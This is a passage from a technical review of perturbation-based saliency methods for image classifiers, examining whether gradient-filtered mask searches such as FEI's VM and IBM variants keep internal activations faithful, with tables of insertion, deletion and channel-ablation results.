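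A high score alone doesn't settle the matter, though. Anything that copies enough of a goldfish photograph will score well for "goldfish".

### Rebuilding a photograph from noise

Zhang and McMillan illustrate this worry with an experiment in the September 2025 version of their paper. They started from random noise instead of a masked photograph and adjusted the pixels, within the valid range, to raise VGG-16's category score. The photograph influenced the process only through the filters, which compared the activations with their clean values.

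The methods largely recovered the photograph. VM gave the best reconstruction, IVM and IBM gave comparable ones, and AVM gave noisy images. Zhang and McMillan count this as a success because, if similar hidden activations imply a similar input, a filter that preserves activations should recover the original image. They take the noisy result as a sign that AVM may preserve the wrong thing. The latest version of the paper no longer includes the experiment.

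VM's success here follows almost directly from its rule. Apart from exact ties, a gradient survives VM only if it moves the unit towards its clean value, so every surviving gradient has the form

$$\hat{\gamma}_j = w_j\,\text{sign}(\tilde{h}_j - h_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

This is the gradient of $\sum_j w_j|\tilde{h}_j - h_j|$ with the weights held fixed. The last filter before the pixels is at the first layer, so each update is a step toward reducing a weighted distance between the current first-layer activations and those of the photograph. This is feature inversion at an early layer, and the category affects only the weights, so we should expect to recover the photograph whatever the category. AVM does not have this property because it lets units above their clean values move in any direction.

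The experiment is thus good evidence that VM pulls the search towards the clean activations, and also a reason to distrust the maps. A search for a mask cannot create new pixels, but it can favour pixels that help to match the first layer, such as strong edges and areas that contrast with the reference. These could rank highly for any category. The September text reports no run with a different target category, such as a search for "teapot" with the filters from a dog photograph. If that search also returned the dog, the content would clearly come from the filters.

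Some of Wagner and colleagues' results suggest that their filter, at least, does not simply copy the input image. With the filter on, the search for "limousine" in the lizard photograph returned an almost plain grey image instead of a lizard. In photographs with two objects, such as an elkhound and a ball, FGVis highlighted whichever object they asked about, even where the two overlapped.

Their explanations of school buses on VGG-16 kept the yellow, while those of minivans focused on edges and mostly dropped the colour. To check this, they swapped the colour channels of the original photographs. VGG-16 still recognised 83.3 per cent of the 21 minivans that it had classified correctly, but only 8.3 per cent of the 42 school buses. If the FGVis filter had just copied the photograph, the explanations of minivans would have kept their colours too. We can't assume that VM also avoids copying,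 because FGVis lets the search move a unit up or down when it is below its clean value, as ordinary gradients do.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from methods like guided backpropagation, which resemble the image, show the input information that the network uses in its decision rather than a score for each input. Such maps might still be useful for inspecting a model. But this argument does not help FEI much, because FEI's maps are meant to rank pixels, and insertion and deletion test them as rankings.

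### Randomising the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this into a standard test. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and another randomises a single layer at a time. If a method merely copies the image, its map should stay the same through the early stages of randomisation, as guided backpropagation's does. Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such tests.

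Zhang and McMillan ran the cumulative version on FEI-IBM with VGG-16 and a photograph of a sea lion. They randomised the dense layers, then the last convolutional ones. According to the September text, the map lost its focus on the animal and became noisy after they randomised a single layer. The latest version of the paper describes a more gradual loss, in which the object's shape disappeared before the fine edges. An edge pattern remained, which they attribute to the early layers that still had their trained weights. They conclude that FEI depends on learned parameters rather than a built-in preference for edges.

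This is a fair reply to the claim that the filtered search only copies the photograph, since a copy would have kept the sea lion. But it rests on one displayed photograph and one variant, IBM, with no measurement. VM is a harder case than IBM and the most important variant to test, because it rebuilds images best and has more in common with guided backpropagation. The surviving edges are also a concern, because the map still highlights them after the dense layers are randomized, when nothing in the network connects them with sea lions. We don't know how much of the original map consists of the same edges.

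*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared pixel rankings before and after randomising the weights. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, randomising just the last layer brought the rank correlation close to zero. Sixt and colleagues measured the structural similarity of maps for 200 images, both after randomising weights and after switching to a random category.

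Even clearly passing a sanity check would be only modest evidence, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. The paper compared maps from a random network with maps from networks trained on images that combine several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test.

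Displayed maps can also mislead because of coding errors. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment, their guided backpropagation maps did not match the published ones. They traced the difference to a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical while the early layers changed.

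## Balancing preservation against the output score

FEI combines EQO's nested masks with a gradient filter. The search still raises the category's logit as far as it can, but the filter limits how it can do so. The resulting drop in a map's output score depends on the filter and on ordinary settings such as the length of the search.

### One run of FEI

In the goldfish example, which uses VGG-16 and the VM filter, the program runs the clean photograph through the network once and stores the activations at every convolutional layer. These stored activations stay fixed for the rest of the run.

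The search then proceeds as in EQO, starting from a plain random colour. At each step, the program runs the network on the masked input and backpropagates the gradient from the logit. At each convolutional layer, it compares the current activations with the stored ones, zeroes the gradients that VM does not allow, and passes the rest to the layer below. The gradient that reaches the pixels and the area penalty together determine how the mask changes.

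Each of the five masks gets 100 steps, from the smallest kept area to the largest, for a total of 500 forward and 500 backward passes. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

Zhang and McMillan report 1.58 seconds per map, compared with 6.34 seconds for RISE and 33.50 for extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM is much faster than all three because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

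### What the settings change

All settings below use VM on VGG-16 and ImageNet. The defaults are five levels, 100 steps per level and an area weight of 0.1. Squared error measures the difference between clean and masked activations at the end of the convolutional part.

| Setting changed | Total steps | Insertion | Deletion | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 500 | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 |
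| Three levels | 300 | 0.509 | 0.107 | 0.568 |
| Nine levels | 900 | 0.532 | 0.125 | 0.547 |
| 50 steps per level | 250 | 0.491 | 0.088 | 0.624 |
| 200 steps per level | 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.125 | 0.527 |
| 300 steps per level | 1,500 | 0.518 | 0.129 | 0.521 |
| Area weight 1 | 500 | 0.513 | 0.113 | 0.550 |
| Area weight 0.01 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.131 | 0.543 |
| Area weight 0.001 | 500 | 0.339 | 0.148 | 0.785 |

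Three levels seem like a good choice because they save two fifths of the steps and lose almost nothing. The area weight hardly matters as long as it is large enough to hold each mask to its target area. Between 0.1 and 1, the weight has a minor effect and the ensemble removes the need for hyperparameters, as Zhang and McMillan wrote in September 2025, but at 0.001 the insertion score drops by a third.

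Lengthening the search from 50 to 300 steps per level improves the insertion score and the match with the clean activations, but steadily worsens the deletion score, from 0.088 to 0.129. The deletion score is a poor substitute for checking internal activations, because unconstrained EQO does badly on both deletion and the match, while a longer search worsens deletion as it improves the match.

Zhang and McMillan tried optimising deletion directly with the VM filter on, and the maps did badly on both deletion and insertion. The VM rule may explain why. A deletion search has to lower the activations of units that support the category, but on the clean photograph every unit is at its clean value, and VM blocks any decrease from there. The filter therefore works against the deletion objective, whereas an insertion search mostly has to restore activations that the mask has removed.

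### What the filters cost

On ImageNet with VGG-16, the insertion score is 0.729 without a filter, 0.566 with IBM and 0.512 with VM. IBM therefore lowers the score by 22 per cent and VM by 30 per cent. Both scores are still higher than the 0.487 of FG-VCE, the best comparison method.

VM also improves the deletion score, from 0.185 to 0.117. This reverses most of the harm from the unfiltered search, but the score is still no better than those of ordinary methods.

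IBM keeps more of the score because it lets units that were active on the clean photograph become more active. Some of its extra 0.054 may come from real evidence that VM makes hard to use, and some from units driven well beyond their clean values. On VGG-16, IBM matches the clean activations somewhat less closely. Applying VM to only the first four layers, as in the earlier layer experiment, gives nearly the same trade-off between match and score.

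On ResNet-50, IBM matches the clean activations about as well as VM does:

| Network and dataset | Squared error, VM | Squared error, IBM | Cosine, VM | Cosine, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.629 | 0.688 | 0.658 |
| VGG-16, CUB-200-2011 | 0.349 | 0.402 | 0.822 | 0.804 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200-2011 | 0.267 | 0.280 | 0.855 | 0.849 |

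In the December 2025 text, IBM ranks first or second on insertion for all four combinations of network and dataset. Its deletion scores are among the best outside the gradient methods, which do well on deletion but poorly on insertion. FG-VCE performs about as well as IBM with VGG-16 on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, but much worse on ImageNet.

The December text concludes from these results that internal faithfulness requires no sacrifice in output scores, but this holds only in comparison with other published methods. Compared with the same search without a filter, the output score on VGG-16 is worse by 0.163 for IBM and 0.217 for VM. The latest text describes the choice between IBM and VM as a trade-off, which fits the numbers better.

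The trade-off also varies between architectures. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, VM scores 0.513 on insertion, well below the 0.588 of Grad-CAM, which uses no mask search. On DeiT-Small, VM scores 0.609, slightly above the best comparison method at 0.596.

The placement of the filters may be part of the reason. In ConvNeXt-Tiny they follow every activation function, while in DeiT-Small they cover only the attention half of each block and not the dense layers, so the DeiT search may be less constrained. This is a guess, and testing it would require filtering DeiT's dense layers as well.

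### Why the filter once appeared to raise the score

Anyone who reads only the September 2025 text will come away with the opposite picture. There the filter raises the output score:

| Text | No filter | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, preservation score | 0.511 | 0.656 |
| Latest text, insertion score | 0.729 | 0.566 |

Both rows are for VGG-16. The preservation score is the insertion test run backwards, starting from the photograph and removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. Both directions produce the same masked images, so the different names do not explain the reversal in the results.

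A change in the test alone is also unlikely to be the cause. The unfiltered score rose by 0.218 while the IBM score fell by 0.090, and a gentler or harsher test would normally move both in the same direction. Something in the search probably changed too, and there are at least three possibilities for what it was.

The first difference is the reference, the values that replace masked pixels. An unfiltered mask can depend on the colour used to optimise it and fail when the test uses another. The September text allows either a fixed background or random values, while the later search draws a new solid colour at every step, so masks that depend on one colour score poorly. If the September search varied the replacements too little, its unfiltered masks might have transferred badly. In the later experiments, though, the unfiltered search beats VM when both search and test use zeros, when both use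 blur, and when the search uses random colours and the test uses zeros.

*Back to the Baseline* reports that, across 11 references and 14,000 explanations on ResNet-50, the insertion ranking of methods was fairly stable, while the deletion ranking changed a great deal. Changing the test reference is therefore unlikely to reverse an insertion ranking among ordinary methods. An unrestricted search could be more sensitive to this change because it can adapt its mask to the replacement.

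The objective may also have changed. The September text defines a pixel's influence through the category's probability, but the latest search maximises the logit. When the probability is 0.99, raising the logit by 1 brings it only to 0.996, so a search on probabilities has little left to gain, while a search on logits can keep increasing the margin. A larger margin could help a soft mask keep its score when the test converts it into whole pixels, and an unfiltered search is the least constrained in building one. This would explain the rise in the unfiltered score but not the fall in IBM's.

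An area penalty that was too weak, or that started weak and grew during the search, could also have degraded the unfiltered masks in September. With VM, setting the penalty's weight too low cut the insertion score from 0.512 to 0.339. This explanation holds only if the penalty did not also degrade the results for IBM.

All three explanations are conjecture. The published tests of the area weight and the objective keep VM on, so they do not show how an unfiltered search responds to the same changes. Running the unfiltered search with the September settings and changing one setting at a time would show which explanation, if any, is correct.

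Until someone does that, the later result is safer to use. It holds for two networks and two datasets, and the matched-reference comparison gives confidence intervals well away from zero. We should also expect it, because a filter that blocks some of the search's moves can raise the score only if the unfiltered search was working badly. The September claim that filtering improves output scores should not be cited as a general finding.

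### Choosing a variant

Zhang and McMillan now recommend VM as the default and IBM for users who care most about output scores. In December they also recommended AVM for networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-50. They dropped that advice from the latest text, and rightly so, because AVM often produces the target category from a black image on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also has skip connections.

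On VGG-16, VM is the sensible method to start with for finding which pixels supported a particular prediction. IBM suits other purposes, such as finding a small part of the image that restores the category, provided the hidden layers are checked separately. The case for VM is weaker on ResNet-50, because IBM preserves activations nearly as well there. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it would be wise to make a Grad-CAM map as well and see where the two maps disagree.

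The insertion score should not be used to choose between variants, because it would always favor using no filter. It is more useful to run the unfiltered search on the same images and report both scores. The gap shows how much higher the search can score without constraints on the hidden layers, though even a large gap does not prove rerouting.

### Recent searches without an internal check

Several methods from 2026 optimise insertion scores directly and do not compare hidden activations with their clean values. According to *Back to the Baseline*, 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from images far from the training distribution, while 80 per cent of the deletion score comes from fairly ordinary images. Optimising insertion alone is therefore risky, because the search focuses mostly on images where the network's behaviour is least familiar.

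Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a separate network to produce maps, which they call AHA. Its training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Sorting gets in the way, because a small change in a map usually leaves the order of the pixels as it was and so gives no gradient. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking. It compares each region's score $a_i$ with a series of evenly spaced target positions $p_j$ through

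$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2,$$

adds random noise during training, and converts the result into fractional places by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns. Suppose two regions score 0.6 and 0.5 and the target positions are 1 and 0.5. Without noise, and with the softness setting at 0.1, the higher-scoring region gets 62 per cent of first place and the other gets 38 per cent. A slight change in either score changes these shares, so the search has a gradient to follow.

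Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising single pixels could exploit fine artefacts and weaknesses of the particular architecture. Their safeguards are:

- ranking regions on a grid, with between 7 and 28 cells per side;
- changing the size and position of the grid at random;
- penalising isolated peaks in the map.

All of these constrain the shape of the map, as Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness penalties do. Training one network for all of ImageNet may add some protection, since a trick that works on a single photograph is of little use across the dataset. Optionally tuning the network on the image being explained gives up some of that protection.

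These are the results on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, averaged over black, grey and blurred references:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.286 | 0.014 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.121 | 0.547 |

MDA (Metric-Driven Attributions) optimises the order and strength of patches separately for each image. TIS only removes sets of tokens and measures the effect, yet it beats MDA on both insertion and deletion, so direct optimisation does not guarantee a better result. Unlike Unconstrained EQO, AHA improves both scores, but it also trains on both, so its good deletion score is not independent evidence that the maps are sound. Schinagl and colleagues also tested the maps with ROAD and against outlines of objects, and acknowledge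 that insertion and deletion are only proxies. These tests concern outputs and locations, so a rerouted mask could pass them.

A second group of methods searches over regions without using gradients. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each photograph into about 64 regions. The basic greedy search repeatedly adds whichever region raises the target score most. It can miss regions that are useful only in combination, so their method, TRACE, samples many masks with a fixed number of regions, keeps the best, and makes the regions that recur in them more likely to be sampled. The greedy search then continues from the best mask found.

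On correctly classified images, TRACE raised ResNet-101's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. On the CLIP network RN101, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. Unconstrained EQO changed both scores in the same directions, but by much more. Redundant evidence could produce this pattern as easily as rerouting could. The pattern did not appear on questions about whether an object is in a picture, where TRACE slightly improved both scores for two models that process images and text.

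Using regions instead of pixels leaves far fewer possible masks and removes most fine patterns, which probably makes rerouting harder. Rerouting is still possible, though, as the example of dropping tokens showed.

Gu and colleagues also use TRACE to correct wrong answers by searching for a set of regions that, when shown alone, makes the model answer correctly. One mask was enough in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. This is a useful repair, but it searches for an answer that the model did not give on the full picture. The mask may have removed something misleading or created a new stimulus for the desired answer, and the repair rate does not distinguish between the two.

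*PhaseWin* (2026) cuts the number of model runs in the greedy search by a factor of about 1.9 for classification and 2.8 for image captions. It concludes that explicit region search is more reliable than local saliency estimates when attributions are evaluated by insertion and deletion. The restriction to these scores matters because a search should do well on the score it optimises.

A distance penalty could be added to these region searches, but gradient filters cannot, because the searches use no gradients. The program would read the hidden activations during each forward pass it already makes, measure their distance from the clean values, and subtract that distance from the output score before comparing masks. This requires access to hidden layers, which users of a closed model do not have, and it brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's weight.

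## Testing whether a map depends on the original computation

Insertion and deletion scores cannot reveal rerouting. Detecting it requires either running the search on an image that contains no evidence or examining the network's internals, and Zhang and McMillan do both. Their figures below come from the latest version of their paper unless a date is given.

### Explaining an all-black image

Wagner and colleagues introduced the black-image test as a variant of their experiment with absent categories. They used FGVis to explain a completely black image as each of 998 ImageNet categories. Without the gradient filter, the search produced every category on all four networks, including a convincing "iguana". With the filter, it produced at most one.

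Zhang and McMillan run the test on EQO as follows:

1. Record the category that the network predicts for the black image.
2. For each of the other 999 categories, search for a mask that raises that category's score. The reference is mid-grey, so the mask can draw in shades between black and grey.
3. Apply the finished mask and count a success if the network's top prediction is the requested category.

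Unconstrained EQO succeeded in 92.8 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the network. With VM, the rate was 0 to 0.1 per cent, or at most one category. With IVM and IBM, it was at most 0.4 per cent. The IBM result has improved since the September 2025 text, which reported a rate of 4.2 per cent on AlexNet.

AVM did badly on AlexNet and VGG-16, where it produced the requested category in 93.8 and 95.2 per cent of trials, but well on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, where the rates were 0.1 per cent and zero. It failed because it lets units that were inactive on the clean input switch on and grow. The successes are harder to explain. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which might weaken a one-sided rule, but ConvNeXt-Tiny has them too, and its rate was 20.7 per cent. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the outcome depends on the whole design of a network's blocks, not on skip connections alone.

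VM's low rate is less impressive than it looks because the "clean" activations in this test are those of the black image itself. VM therefore resists any move away from a state that the network does not classify as an iguana or anything else on the list, which nearly ensures a low rate. The result is still informative, because a filter only slows the movement of a blocked unit and the search could still have reached the target gradually. But a method that returned an empty mask for every image would pass the test perfectly.

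The test also measures what a search can produce when the image contains no real evidence for the target class. A photograph of a goldfish contains plenty of evidence for "goldfish", so a search for that class may succeed without creating artificial evidence.

### Similarity to the clean activations

The next test uses real photographs. For each map, the program runs the insertion test from a zero reference, adding pixels in the order that the map gives. At every step it compares one layer's activations with their values on the clean photograph, then averages the squared error and the cosine similarity over the steps. These are the results at the end of the convolutional part of each network, on ImageNet:

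| Method | VGG-16 error | VGG-16 cosine | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.545 | 0.688 | 0.412 | 0.758 |
| IVM | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.435 | 0.743 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.573 | 0.640 | 0.495 | 0.708 |
| Score-CAM | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.491 | 0.709 |
| IBM | 0.629 | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.757 |
| Lift-CAM | 0.648 | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.704 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.661 |
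| RISE | 0.731 | 0.561 | 0.588 | 0.654 |
| FG-VCE | 0.742 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.677 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.755 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.701 |
| IIA | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.514 | 0.694 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.862 | 0.491 | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| AVM | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.399 | 0.766 |
| Gradient | 0.984 | 0.370 | 0.736 | 0.546 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.173 | 0.260 | 0.817 | 0.485 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 3.619 | 0.344 | 1.494 | 0.592 |

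(Score-CAM and Lift-CAM are relatives of Grad-CAM, and IIA extends Integrated Gradients to hidden layers.)

The error for Unconstrained EQO on VGG-16 is too large to come from lost evidence. A mask that only weakened activations could never have an error above the mean square of the clean activations, which is the error it would get by silencing the whole layer. VM's figures give a rough limit for that mean square. At a given cosine, the error cannot be less than the mean square times $1 - \cos^2$, so the mean square is at most about

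$$\frac{0.545}{1 - 0.688^2} \approx 1.03.$$

This is only an estimate, because it treats averages over many images as if they came from one. But 3.619 is so far above the estimate that Unconstrained EQO must be adding a lot of activity that the photograph did not produce.

The extra activity builds up with depth. At layer 3 of VGG-16, Integrated Gradients disturbs the activations slightly more than Unconstrained EQO, with an error of 3.164 against 2.823. Both maps scatter their top pixels, which creates edges everywhere. By layer 15, the error for Unconstrained EQO is about one and a half times that for Integrated Gradients, and by layer 29 it is three times as large. This is probably because searching for a high category score arranges the pixels so that later layers respond strongly, while Integrated Gradients doesn't search for a high score.

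The differences among the other methods are harder to interpret. VM, the filter meant to keep activations near their clean values, has one of the best matches. This confirms that the filter works, but it isn't independent evidence that the maps are better, because VM more or less optimises similarity. Its lead is also small on VGG-16. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM do nothing to preserve activations, yet they have a lower error than IBM.

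The same circularity affects the transformer result. On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan measured the match at the output of the last attention module, one of the places where VM filters the gradients. The cosine similarity was 0.918 for VM, 0.858 to 0.871 for five ordinary methods, and 0.826 for Unconstrained EQO.

### Switching off the channels behind the prediction

The clean-pathway independence ratio, ρ, comes from an intervention and does not use the distances that the filters try to reduce. If a map's score depends on the features that produced the clean prediction, it should fall when the program switches those features off. Zhang and McMillan compute the ratio like this:

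1. Run the clean photograph and note the top category and its probability.
2. At the last convolutional block, try zeroing each channel in turn, and keep off the one whose loss lowers that probability most. VGG-16 has 512 channels there and ResNet-50 has 2,048.
3. With that channel off, try each of the remaining ones and switch off the next most damaging. Continue until the probability is at most half its original value.
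4. Run the insertion test for every method's map, once with the network intact and once with the selected channels off. The ratio of the two scores is ρ.

The selection depends only on the photograph and the network, so every method faces the same set of missing channels.

The three-input network from earlier shows how the ratio should behave. Unit $h_1$ supplies the entire clean output, so the procedure selects only $h_1$. When $h_1$ is turned off, the output for the mask that keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from 6 to 0, a ratio of 0. The output for the rerouted mask that keeps $x_2$ and $x_3$ falls only from 5 to 3, a ratio of 0.6. The output for a mask that keeps only $x_3$ does not change, so its ratio is 1.

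On a real network, a good map will not reach a ρ of 0. The selected channels only have to halve the probability of the full photograph, so a mask that changed nothing would give a ρ near 0.5. Partly masked photographs tend to contain less surplus evidence, which probably explains why most methods score below 0.5. A ρ of 0.36 therefore does not mean that 36 per cent of the score comes from rerouting.

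These are the results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The surviving score is the insertion score multiplied by ρ. It is approximate because it is calculated by multiplying two averages rather than averaging the products for each photograph.

| Method | VGG-16 ρ | VGG-16 surviving score | ResNet-50 ρ | ResNet-50 surviving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.793 | 0.58 | 0.822 | 0.70 |
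| IBM | 0.423 | 0.24 | 0.458 | 0.29 |
| FG-VCE | 0.418 | 0.20 | 0.457 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.18 | 0.433 | 0.24 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.368 | 0.17 | 0.408 | 0.21 |
| VM | 0.360 | 0.18 | 0.422 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.358 | 0.17 | 0.421 | 0.23 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.18 |

With the key channels turned off, unconstrained EQO still scores slightly higher on VGG-16 than any other method does on the intact network. This is the best evidence that its high insertion scores depend much less than other methods' scores on the features that produced the clean prediction.

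VM, however, does no better than methods with no activation constraint. On VGG-16, its ratio is almost the same as those of RISE and Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, it is higher than those of RISE and extremal perturbation, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But VM's ratio is slightly lower than those of these methods on photographs of birds with VGG-16 (0.410, against 0.442 for RISE and 0.418 for Grad-CAM++), and it is the lowest on ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.492, against 0.514 for RISE and 0.865 for Unconstrained EQO).

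The filter seems to repair a fault that direct optimisation introduces. RISE averages random masks and Grad-CAM++ combines the feature maps of one low-resolution layer, so neither searches freely enough to have this fault. Switching from either method to VM would not make the map depend more on the clean channels, though on VGG-16 it would give a higher insertion score at about the same ρ.

A low ratio is not enough to recommend a map, either. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients has the lowest ratio, at 0.335, but its insertion score is already so poor that it can't drop much further.

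AVM can produce almost any category from a black image on VGG-16, while IBM almost never can. Yet their ratios on photographs are practically equal, at 0.424 and 0.423. A search that can fabricate a category evidently does not necessarily rely on fabrication when the photograph contains real evidence.

### Is the drop specific to those channels?

Switching off channels might lower a score only because the network has lost capacity. To check this, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels instead, three times per photograph. The ratios were between 0.993 and 1.001 for every method they compared on VGG-16, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drop.

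They also varied the layer and the stopping point on 1,000 photographs. Stopping at 25 per cent of the original probability means switching off more channels than stopping at 75 per cent, so the ratios are lower. Each cell gives ρ for Unconstrained EQO, VM and Grad-CAM++, in that order:

| VGG-16 layer | Stop at 25% | Stop at 50% | Stop at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.820 / 0.244 / 0.250 | 0.867 / 0.407 / 0.408 | 0.906 / 0.576 / 0.567 |
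| 22 | 0.835 / 0.252 / 0.257 | 0.878 / 0.414 / 0.413 | 0.916 / 0.588 / 0.580 |
| 29 | 0.726 / 0.209 / 0.214 | 0.799 / 0.361 / 0.360 | 0.852 / 0.511 / 0.505 |

The gap between Unconstrained EQO and the others remains under every choice, and VM and Grad-CAM++ always stay within 0.009 of each other.

Random channels are a weak control, though, because most channels in a late layer may matter little to any one photograph, while the selected channels may matter to almost every prediction. Li and Subramani (2026) found this problem in language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They identified the attention heads and dense blocks that mattered for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. Switching off a task's own components usually lowered accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size and composition, but switching off the components for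 a different task lowered it about as much. The difference between a task's own components and another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another.

Li and Subramani found that sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than sets of whole components. An image channel is between a neuron and a component in size, so we can't tell from their result which pattern to expect. The missing control would be easy to run on the goldfish photograph by switching off the channels that supported "teapot" in another photograph and checking whether the insertion score for "goldfish" falls as much.

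Their study also gives a reason to try other ways of selecting the channels, because the two selection methods often disagreed about which components mattered. Their sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared components divided by all components in either set), while the sets that one method chose for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The table above varies the layer and the stopping point but keeps the greedy procedure fixed, so it does not test the effect of changing the selection method.

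What it means for a channel to support a prediction is also ambiguous. The procedure measures softmax probability, which falls if the target's logit drops or a rival's logit rises. Some of the selected channels may therefore lower the logit for "eel", for example, and contribute nothing directly to "goldfish".

### Strong scores are harder to knock down

Another difficulty with ρ is that removing the same amount of evidence can give very different ratios, because probabilities level off near 1. Suppose only two categories compete, and the selected channels contribute 2 points to the goldfish's lead in logits. If the total lead is 2, switching those channels off lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, a ratio of 0.57. If the lead is 8, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, a ratio of almost 1.

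Unconstrained EQO maximises the logit, so it probably has large leads on many images. Part of a lead may come from channels that were quiet on the clean photograph, which is rerouting. Part may also come from channels that supported the clean prediction and were not switched off, but that the mask has raised well above their clean values. That would be a different kind of distortion, and ρ does not distinguish between the two.

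Results for the filtered variants suggest that the second explanation matters to some extent. On VGG-16, VM and IVM, which discourage a unit from rising above its clean value, have ratios of 0.360 and 0.365. IBM and AVM, which let active units grow, have ratios of about 0.42. This pattern does not hold on ResNet-50, where AVM's ratio is slightly below VM's.

ResNet-50 offers a cleaner way to settle the question. After the last block, the network averages each channel over the image and applies a single linear layer, so the category's logit is exactly

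$$f_c = b + \sum_k w_k a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight for the category. For any masked image, we could list each channel's contribution and compare it with the clean one. Growth in channels that contributed almost nothing on the clean photograph would count as rerouting, and growth in the others as amplification. No channel would have to be switched off, and nothing would level off. Zhang and McMillan do not report this breakdown.

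### When the rest of the network reacts

Removing part of a network can change what the remaining parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

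When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late dense layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that disables random units, caused this compensation, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

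Such compensation would make ρ harder to interpret in two places. When the program selects channels, an important one may look unimportant because later layers make up for its loss. During the insertion test, a score may persist because the network has compensated, even though the mask used the original features.

In the ResNet-50 test, the program zeroes the averaged channels just before the final linear layer, so no later hidden units can compensate. Unconstrained EQO still has a ratio of 0.822, which compensation therefore cannot explain. Some compensation is possible in VGG-16, which has two hidden dense layers after the intervention, and more hidden layers when the program switches off channels at layers 15 or 22.

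The same difference in structure matters for dormant units, because setting a channel to 0 can activate hidden units in VGG-16's dense layers, while ResNet-50 has no later hidden units. For example, a unit in VGG-16's first dense layer might compute ReLU(1 − $c$), where $c$ is the activation of a selected channel. If $c$ is 2 on the clean photograph, the unit is inactive. Setting $c$ to 0 activates it, and it may then add to the category score. The test for rerouting would then have created a new route itself. Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, described earlier, show that such routes can determine a model's decision when they are present.

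Zero may also be an unusual value for a channel that is active on most photographs, and Zhang and McMillan do not test whether the resulting departure from VGG-16's usual activations is harmless in Grant and colleagues' sense. They tried setting each selected channel to its average value instead, but rejected this because the averages could add evidence of their own, and some ratios rose above 1. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes all the published ratios depend on zeroing.

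### Tokens instead of channels

On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan switch off patch tokens instead of channels. They select the tokens whose removal most lowers the clean prediction, then repeat the insertion test without them. Each token mostly represents one patch of the image, so this version measures whether a map relies on the same places as the clean prediction. It is closer to a deletion test than to a check on hidden features, because a mask could keep the right places and still change what the network computes from them.

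| Method | Token ratio |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.467 |
| SLOC | 0.462 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.453 |
| VM | 0.397 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.387 |
| LeGrad | 0.370 |
| Transformer Explainability | 0.364 |

Over 500 photographs, VM lowered the ratio of the same search by 0.056 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.083). But Unconstrained EQO no longer stands out from the other methods. Its ratio is slightly below those of AttnLRP and SLOC, two ordinary attribution methods included for comparison, and Transformer Explainability does better than VM.

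Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the token test separates methods less well than the channel test, and they base their case for transformers on black images and attention outputs. This evidence is weaker because VM is designed to resist moving away from the black image's activations, and the attention outputs are among the values it filters. A channel test inside DeiT's dense layers, which VM leaves unfiltered, would be more convincing.

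### Stable and connected maps

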